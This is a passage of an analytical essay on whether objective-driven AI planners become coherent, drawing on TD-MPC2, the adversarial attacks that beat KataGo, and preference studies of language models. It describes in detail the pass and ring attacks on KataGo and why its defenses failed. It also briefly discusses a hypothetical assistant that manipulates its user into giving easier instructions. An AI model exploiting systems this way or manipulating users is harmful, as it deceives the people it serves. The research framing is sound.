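Lin and colleagues support their account with two theorems, neither of which is strong evidence. The first limits how far the planner can outperform the policy after a round of training, given the gap in the round before. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a five-step window, the limit allows the gap to grow about fortyfold in a single round. They acknowledge that the bound is quite loose, and a high upper limit doesn't show that the gap grows at all. Under the second theorem, policies that earn different amounts must differ in behavior by at least a certain amount. At the same discount factor, even the largest possible gap in earnings guarantees only that, in some situation, the policies' probabilities of choosing from some set of actions differ by at least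 half a percentage point.

Their experiments are more convincing. In 14 tasks with a simulated humanoid, the controller whose policy they kept close to the planner's actions received on average more than twice as much reward as TD-MPC2. In seven tasks from another benchmark, it did only slightly better on average, mostly because it controlled a simulated dog better. The critic's estimates were also much closer to the reward the policy actually received. TD-MPC2's humanoid made exaggerated movements, while the new controller's tended to move cautiously.

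In one variant, Lin and colleagues trained the policy only to copy the planner's recorded actions, as LeCun would train Mode-1. On two tasks, a trotting dog and a running humanoid, this policy did nearly as well as the version that also used the critic's ratings. In this system, training the policy to imitate the planner made the modes more consistent.

Some disagreement between the policy and the planner has to remain, because the records come from every stage of training and the policy is therefore copying a mixture of the current planner and its weaker predecessors. Imposing the constraint from the start sometimes hampered learning, so Lin and colleagues wait to impose it until the critic's ratings pass a small threshold.

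Search during training also reduces the opposite error, in which the critic underrates good actions. *Dream-MPC* tested how TD-MPC2's critic rated the actions of BMPC, a much stronger controller, in a dog-running task. The critic's estimates were much closer to the truth when TD-MPC2 had trained with its planner than without it, though still too low. *Dream-MPC* suggests that the planner's search had helped the system explore. Many of the planner's candidates are random, so it tries actions that the policy would never produce.

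More search in TD-MPC2 provides better experience during training and makes the controller less dependent on the critic during a task. But a stronger planner behaves less like the policy the critic evaluates, so the mismatch can grow unless the policy learns to imitate the planner more closely.

### Go programs and the trick of passing

Go programs are a cleaner test because their objective is exact. The rules determine who has won, and they are built into the program, so its engineers can't have specified the wrong objective and its world model can't be wrong about how a move changes the board.

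KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in the same way as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. To add a position, it follows moves that the network's estimates favor until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. Each addition is called a visit. During training, KataGo plays against itself. The policy learns to copy the result of the search, and the value learns to predict who wins, so the next search starts from a better network.

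In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't change.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's policy playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game with KataGo behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

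A little search was enough to correct the policy here. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the opponent won only 15% of its games. An opponent that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88%, but this fell to 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits on it couldn't win. So KataGo passes when it acts immediately and plays on after a very short search. This is a real case of a Mode-1 and a Mode-2 that disagree. A short search is enough because the loss is only a few moves away. Once both sides have passed, the game is over, and the result comes from the rules rather than the network's estimate.

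### The ring that search doesn't see

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early and trained a new opponent, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The opponent otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the strategy by studying the games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time and once won after giving it nine free stones at the start.

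Extra search reduced the new opponent's win rate only slowly. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, the opponent won 97% of games. It won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, though these last two figures are based on only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

During these games KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. The search didn't correct this because it relied on the network to evaluate new positions, and the network wrongly evaluated the ring as safe. The search could find the mistake only by following the right moves all the way to the capture.

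A simplified calculation shows why this takes so much computation. Suppose that at each turn only a tenth of the visits follow the line that leads to the capture. The program needs ten times as many visits to look one turn further along that line. It can follow the line for about six turns with a million visits and about seven with 10 million. An opponent that learns to set the trap one turn earlier cancels a tenfold increase in search. Something like this seems to have happened, because in the games that the fully trained opponent won against 10 million visits, the decisive move came longer before the capture than in games played by an earlier version.

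KataGo beats the best human players, amateurs beat the opponent, and the opponent beats KataGo. These results form a circle, but KataGo's preferences don't, since it always prefers winning to losing. It can still be exploited, because a series of moves, each the best by its own estimate, leads to a loss, the worst result under its objective. Whether to call this incoherence depends on what counts as knowledge. The rules of Go imply that the ring of stones is in danger, so a program with unlimited computing power could work this out. KataGo has all the information it needs but can't work out the consequences in time.

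### Three attempts at a defense

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. Within months, the improved program won all 50 test games against the original opponent with only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of its games against the improved program playing at 4,096 visits.

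In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions, along with two other defenses. In each of nine rounds, an opponent looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. They also trained a new program using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the convolutional networks used by KataGo and similar programs were causing the problem.

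Each program won almost all its games against opponents it had trained against, or in the case of the transformer, against the original opponent. Each then lost many games to an opponent that had trained against the new program:

| Program | Visits per move | Wins by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
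| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these opponents used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that the variations look minor to humans and are about equally easy to defend against, but that what the programs learned from one variation didn't carry over smoothly to the next. Another opponent found a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

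The defenses did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, and its training stalled there. Since the same strategy also beat the transformer program, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practices only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake, so its policy can agree closely with the search while both are wrong.

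### Letting the policy only make suggestions

An engineer might say that trouble arises only when the policy acts directly. If the policy merely proposes candidates and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost, the cost function still determines the choice. Adding a candidate to a list can't raise the lowest cost on the list, so by the planner's own scoring a bad suggestion does no harm beyond the time it takes to check.

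This fixes the problem for the robot with the grippers. When it holds A, the policy suggests giving it back, but the planner calculates a cost of 6 for giving it back and 4 for keeping it, so the robot keeps A.

But the argument assumes that the better option is on the list. Suppose the policy supplies every candidate. When the robot holds B, the policy proposes keeping B or buying A, and when the robot holds A, it proposes only giving A back. The planner picks the cheapest candidate each time, and the robot still pays 1 per lap. Engineers can prevent this by always letting the planner do nothing or continue the previous plan, whatever the policy proposes. With a fixed critic and an accurate world model, a planner with these options can't keep losing money by going in circles.

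These extra candidates don't guarantee good choices. If the policy produces the best plan 1% of the time, a list of 20 of its plans will miss it in 82% of cases, and a list of 200 in 13%. If the policy never produces it, a longer list doesn't help. TD-MPC2's random candidates partly address this, but a random sequence of movements for 61 joints is unlikely to be close to a good one.

The argument also assumes that the policy doesn't affect the scores. An engineer can test this by scoring a plan, replacing the policy, and scoring the same plan again. In V-JEPA 2-AC, which scores plans by their distance from a goal image, the score would stay the same. In TD-MPC2, it would change once the critic had learned to rate the new policy, because every plan's score includes the critic's estimate.

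The Vision Language World Model has a related weakness, since the network that proposes the actions also predicts their effects. If it has wrongly learned that a step works, it is likely to propose that step and then give the critic a prediction of success. KataGo's value estimates often fail to correct its policy's mistakes, because one network produces both and learned them from the same games. This happens even though KataGo's policy, too, only guides the search, which can in principle reach any legal move.

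Searching before every action also gives up the speed that was the reason for training the policy. A cheaper option is to let the policy choose and check only its next step. Let V(s) be a fixed critic's rating of state s, with lower ratings better. The robot carries out a step from s to s′ at cost c only if

c + V(s′) < V(s),

and otherwise stays where it is. Every step it takes must then lower the rating, so the robot can never return to where it started. The robot with the grippers would buy A, because 1 + 4 is less than 6, and would refuse to give it back, because 0 + 6 is more than 4.

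This check takes one prediction instead of 5,000, but it needs the world model, which Mode-1 was supposed to leave free. It also blocks any detour whose first step looks worse than standing still. Under the original cost in TwoRoom, which can rise on the way to the doorway, the dot would not set off around the wall even if the policy had learned the route.

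## Whether training removes the incoherence that remains

Engineers train a learned critic to fit the recorded costs better, and they train a fast policy to act more like the planner. So someone can accept that these parts start out incoherent and still expect training to remove most of the incoherence. On this view, the coherence argument describes a pressure on the system's learned parts, rather than proving that a capable system must maximize expected utility. The dispute is then over how strong that pressure is and where it fails to act.

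### Grace's case for a pressure

Grace defends this view against Shah's point that any behavior maximizes some utility function. She accepts the point but disputes what people infer from it. First, people who worry about AI want to know what is likely, not just what is logically possible, and coherence could make some behavior much more common without ruling any out. Second, an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace thinks coherence depends on how an agent's behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

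Grace's example is an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. The deals alone don't show that the program made a mistake, because it may have wanted exactly this sequence or enjoy agreeing to things. But if the mechanism behind its choices favors better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then the program is wasting a dollar a week by its own preferences and has a reason to change them. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to leave once they settle the argument.

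She sees three ways this kind of pressure could change an agent. The agent might reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might reform them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace also guesses where reform would lead. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to end up wanting something unrelated. The reformed agent would want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them, so she expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is, and notes that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, still make the inconsistent choices seen in the Allais experiment.

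AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which pressure toward coherence can lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, since it could instead conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. The page concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter.

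### What training corrects in a planner

Grace was writing about agents in general, whose preferences may be hard to find. In an objective-driven system, engineers write the intrinsic cost and can see which learned parts their training corrects. The most obvious of Grace's routes here is for designers to reform the system, because two common training targets push directly against incoherence.

| Source of incoherence | Training target that reduces it | Where it can survive |
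|---|---|---|
| The critic's ratings contradict one another | Bellman error | Loops that are rare in the training records |
| The policy departs from the planner | Difference between the policy's action and the planner's | Situations in which the policy acted alone |
| The configurator changes the weights between tasks | Neither of these | Any change of task |

LeCun's method of training the critic on recorded costs also discourages contradictions, since two contradictory ratings can't both match the record.

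A critic that keeps learning while the robot works is a mechanical form of self-reform. The robot described earlier circled through three rooms because it rated moving on at 4 and staying at 5, with lower ratings better. With frozen ratings, it would have circled until its battery ran out. Suppose instead that after every move it shifts the rating of that move halfway toward the consistent value. After six moves, the rating for moving on has risen to 5 in the first room, 5.125 in the second and 5.375 in the third. If the robot stays where it is when two ratings tie, it stops there, having lost 6.

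This robot doesn't meet all of AI Impacts' conditions, since it has no view about whether losing charge is a reason to change. It doesn't need one, because the training rule adjusts its ratings anyway. Circling corrects the ratings because every lap adds records of the steps the robot misrated.

Without those laps, the error could easily last, because training lowers the average squared error over all the recorded steps. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, and the critic is exactly right except on the three steps of one ring, where each Bellman error is 1. The average squared error is 3/10,000, which an engineer would probably be happy with, but a robot that follows those ratings loses 3 on every lap of the ring. If the engineer freezes the critic before anyone leads the robot there, the error will remain. If she keeps training the critic, it can correct the ring, but updates on unrelated data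 may then change its ratings elsewhere, as in the churn that Schaul and colleagues measured.

The fast policy misses corrections for a different reason. LeCun trains it on actions the planner found, but when the policy acts alone, the planner produces no actions for it to copy. The robot that gave back its better gripper could do so every busy day without producing a useful training example. Engineers could have the planner work through those situations again at night, but this would take extra computation and correct only mistakes in situations the robot had already faced.

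No training target in the table affects the configurator. If the configurator weights speed heavily in one task and battery use heavily in the next, the robot may use time and energy to fetch a trolley and then use more to put it back. The round trip would leave the robot worse off even if the critic and the policy were perfect for each set of weights.

### Competition and the pretend stock market

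Coherent agents win out only in a contest where incoherence loses. The commenter expected the jokers in Byrnes's pretend stock market to run out of money, and thought that markets push toward coherence even when no trader cares about it. That is right if losing money removes a player from the market. If the teacher refilled everyone's account each morning, the jokers could keep setting funny prices all year.

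Robots compete mostly for customers, who care about deliveries. A robot that accepts a trader's circular offers in one situation out of 10,000 will deliver almost as many parcels as a rival that never does. Buyers comparing the two are more likely to notice the price or the battery life.

The evidence from economics is also mixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and by von Widekind on how such preferences can be stable under evolution. Competition might, for example, protect someone with circular tastes in pizza. If two traders want to sell her the same swaps, each can win her business by charging less than the other, so the cost of each round of swaps falls toward zero, even though she keeps trading in circles.

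### The costs of becoming coherent

Adam Bales, a philosopher whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on, argues that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer has considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An inconsistency does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to use it, and has the right things to trade. Real exploitation usually works in other ways, as when a fraudster lies or a bad employer relies on workers' need for wages. Coherence does not prevent deception, so a perfectly coherent robot will still take the long way round if a trader convinces it that the bridge is closed.

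However, effort spent removing inconsistencies could have gone into better forecasts. Company boards seem to accept this trade-off. When three directors vote, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, yet companies under heavy commercial pressure still decide by majority.

Reform has a further drawback when the incoherent agent carries it out itself. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original agent prefers C.

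Most of these drawbacks are smaller in an objective-driven system. Many critics learn to predict partly by reducing Bellman error, so engineers don't have to choose between accuracy and consistency, at least early in training. The problem with the successor disappears because the intrinsic cost supplies a standard that isn't circular. But the benefits of greater coherence are still limited. Bales allows that pressure may push AI toward approximate coherence, especially in situations that it often meets and in which exploitation is a serious risk. Training on an average error has a similar effect, since it corrects common mistakes long before rare ones.

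#### Problems too large to solve exactly

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that exact maximization is often impossible in practice, citing a result by Camara. For certain simple classes of utility function, an agent can compute choices that obey the axioms in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a large class of other functions, no such method is available, and the agent can only approximately maximize its utility.

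Suppose a robot has to choose which of 40 parcels to load, and the value of each depends on which others are on board. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible loads. A planner that samples a few thousand will often miss the best one, and may choose differently on another day for no good reason. The engineers could make it consistent by giving it a simpler rule, such as always loading the lightest parcels first. Its choices would then fit a utility function that values low weight, but not the objective the engineers wrote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recognize that an agent can satisfy the axioms if it gives up on even coming close to the best result under its original utility function.

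When training makes a policy more consistent, the engineers also need to know what it has become consistent with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues repeat Shah's objection that coherence alone predicts little. That objection doesn't apply to the planner, because its cost is built in. But a policy trained to be quick may have moved toward a simpler rule of its own, and we can find out only by comparing its choices with the planner's cost.

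#### Coherence across tasks

Removing the last inconsistencies might also make a machine more dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the current state s and on a context c, such as the user's latest instruction. If the system cares about the total over time,

U = R(s[1], c[1]) + … + R(s[T], c[T]),

then its preferences across all contexts are complete, and it has a reason to manipulate the context. It might persuade the user to give it easier instructions.

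The configurator's weights act like such a context. Suppose a step of delivery work has a cost of 5 under a robot's delivery weights, and a step of tidying has a cost of 1 under its tidying weights. A planner that counts only the cost of its current task has no preference about which task comes next, so it may waste charge fetching and returning the trolley. A planner that minimizes the total cost over all its tasks would avoid that waste, but it would have an incentive to keep its owner from asking for a delivery, because each step spent tidying instead would lower its total by 4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer systems whose preferences are complete only within a task. Engineers who agree would deliberately leave some of the incoherence in place.

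### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Most measurements of how coherence changes with scale come from language models. These models usually have no written cost function and no planner that searches for the action with the lowest cost, so the results may not apply to a system like LeCun's.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one event over the other.

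They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their version, the utility of an outcome isn't a single number but varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that the model's choices can be somewhat random. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts a gap between averages into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap that is large compared with the spread gives nearly 100%. If one set of averages and spreads predicts most of a model's answers, its stated preferences are close to a single ranking.

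The fit was better for larger models. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular. If a model decided each pair by flipping a coin, a quarter of all triples would be, so this is strong evidence that the answers reflect some common ordering.

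Mazeika and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about Completeness. They treat decisive answers as a sign of it, though they acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or random. A model with a preferential gap can't express it when "A" and "B" are the only answers, so it may look exactly like an indifferent model. Averaging over the order of the options hides another inconsistency. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome that labels, gets a probability of 50% for every pair, so it looks indifferent between all 500 outcomes when it is only responding to the position of the options.

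These are also stated preferences. Answering the questions didn't require a model to give anything up, so the answers can't show whether it would refuse a circular series of trades while carrying out a long task. An engineer testing a planner would compare its choices with a cost function she had fixed in advance, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to the answers afterwards. They did check the fit on comparisons they had held back, which makes it more informative than Shah's recipe for finding a utility function that a twitching robot maximizes.

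### Do larger models fail more randomly?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things at different times. They split a system's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a robot tries 30 times to reach a shelf. If it always stops 2 metres to the left, the bias is 2, the variance is 0 and the average squared error is 4, so the error-incoherence is 0. If it stops 2 metres to the left in half the runs and 2 metres to the right in the others, the bias is 0 and the variance is 4, so the error-incoherence is 1.

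They gave several language models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In one case, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

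Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance also made up a smaller share of the remaining errors. On the hardest questions, its share tended to grow with size, though the trend was noisy and Llama 3, one of the two other model families they tested, didn't show it. They conclude that making models larger is unlikely to remove error-incoherence by itself.

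#### A share of the errors

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise while the total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but the large model has a fifth of the variance and an eighth of the total error. A robot whose variance fell more slowly than its bias would still be improving.

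The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the technical definition of "incoherence" uninteresting and objects that the paper and its publicity shift between that definition and the word's ordinary meaning. A commenter on the post says the measure has little or nothing to do with whether a system reasons incoherently, and finds the premise hard to reconcile with the industry's effort to build models that stay on course through increasingly long tasks.

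The example of the robot in the three rooms supports the commenter's point. If the robot starts in the same room and circles in the same way every time, all its runs end in the same place, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though it loses 3 on every lap. If a planner chose at random between two equally good routes, its position halfway would have a high variance, but nobody could exploit it. So the results of Hägele and colleagues don't conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still give a different answer to a hard science question each time.

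*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the hot mess paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors become less systematic, but argues that the hot mess paper's measure combines at least three mechanisms that need different remedies. That would matter for planners too. A robot's final position might vary because its search is random, because its critic changed between runs, or because its policy sometimes acted in place of the planner, and a single variance figure would not distinguish these causes.

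One part of the study did deal with utility functions directly. It reused a survey of 15 people, four of whom drew up a list of 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by how well one fixed utility function would explain each entity's behavior. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is some evidence of how people see intelligent beings, but the survey did not measure behavior.

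### Networks that copied an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues' experiment with synthetic data is the closest they come to LeCun's Mode-1. They wrote an optimizer, a program that moves a point step by step toward the lowest place on a curved surface. The height of the surface was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A is a table of numbers that sets the slopes. They made the surface 50 times steeper in one direction than in another, so that it resembled a long, narrow valley. The optimizer always moved 0.005 in the steepest downward direction.

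They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and kept a tenth for checking. They wrote positions and steps as strings of digits and trained transformers to predict the next step from the current position, much as a language model predicts the next word. The smallest network had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million. In the test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps from each, computing every new position from its own predictions.

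The larger networks followed the optimizer's path for longer and finished lower on the surface. But as the networks grew, the bias in their final positions fell much faster than the variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over a long series of steps. The smaller networks had less variance late in the run than one might expect, because they lost the path and stalled.

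This is some evidence that an amortized policy doesn't become a faithful copy of its planner as it grows. The larger copies were better, but small mistakes still added up over thousands of steps. Each network always wrote its top-rated digit, so it followed a fixed rule at every position, and the variance came from the different starting points, not from chance. The rule led to different places instead of one. Hägele and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the paths went in circles.

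The networks' steps also weren't checked against the cost function. In an objective-driven system, engineers know f and could reject any step that didn't lower it, much as they could check a fast policy's steps against a fixed critic. Hägele and colleagues tried a different correction, averaging several of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. They point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

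Hägele and colleagues attribute their results partly to the nature of the models. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its next state follows from its current one, and very few possible dynamical systems minimize a fixed loss. They infer that we should not expect a model to become an optimizer without a lot of effort. But training doesn't draw systems at random, so we can't infer from the rarity of optimizers how much effort is enough. In an objective-driven system, engineers also write the search themselves, so the argument applies only to the critic, the policy and the other learned parts.

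### Counting losses per loop

Engineers could test the fourth view on a system with a written cost, because they can use it to measure a loss by the system's own standard. They would need a simulated warehouse in which every move adds to the intrinsic cost and the robot can undo any move. Before the run, they would fix the intrinsic cost, the weights and the encoder. Then they would look for trips on which the robot returned to an earlier state without having learned anything new, and add up the intrinsic cost of each trip.

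The common loops would show up in ordinary deliveries. To find the rare ones, the engineers would train an adversary to choose the robot's starting positions and the trades it is offered, and reward the adversary for the robot's losses. They would have to train it against each version of the robot, because KataGo's defenses stopped the old attacks but still failed against newly trained opponents.

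The engineers would repeat the test with larger networks, longer searches, and the critic either frozen or learning. If the pressure toward coherence is strong, the largest loss per loop that the adversary can find should keep falling as the networks grow. If training mainly corrects what the records contain, the average loss on ordinary deliveries should fall while the largest loss per loop levels off. If computation is the limit, the losses should depend more on search length than on network size, and each further reduction should take much more searching than the last.

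A planner that meets the conditions of the proof about fixed critics would be a control, since it can't keep losing money through a cycle of trades. If the adversary made it do so, the cause would be something other than the critic's ratings, most likely the world model. Another run would change the configurator's weights from task to task. Neither of the main training targets acts on those weights, so the money lost in that run should stay about the same however large the networks become.

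When a policy departs from its planner, the engineers would also want to know whether it is pursuing a different goal or none. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a way to estimate this. They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions each, gave half of them policies that were optimal for some randomly chosen reward, and gave the other half random policies. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The measure of goal-directedness for a policy π is

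G(π) = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability, according to the classifier, that π came from the optimal group. A policy that the classifier considers 80% likely to be optimal for some reward has a G of 4.

Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often, and this was the most useful clue. It fits Wentworth's theorem, in which a robot that stays wherever it is can't be steering toward any outcome. But an engineer who relied on this clue alone would misjudge the robot in the three rooms. Standing still is the right choice there, yet the robot that circles until its battery dies would look more goal-directed than the one that stays put. She can avoid the mistake because she knows how much battery a move uses.
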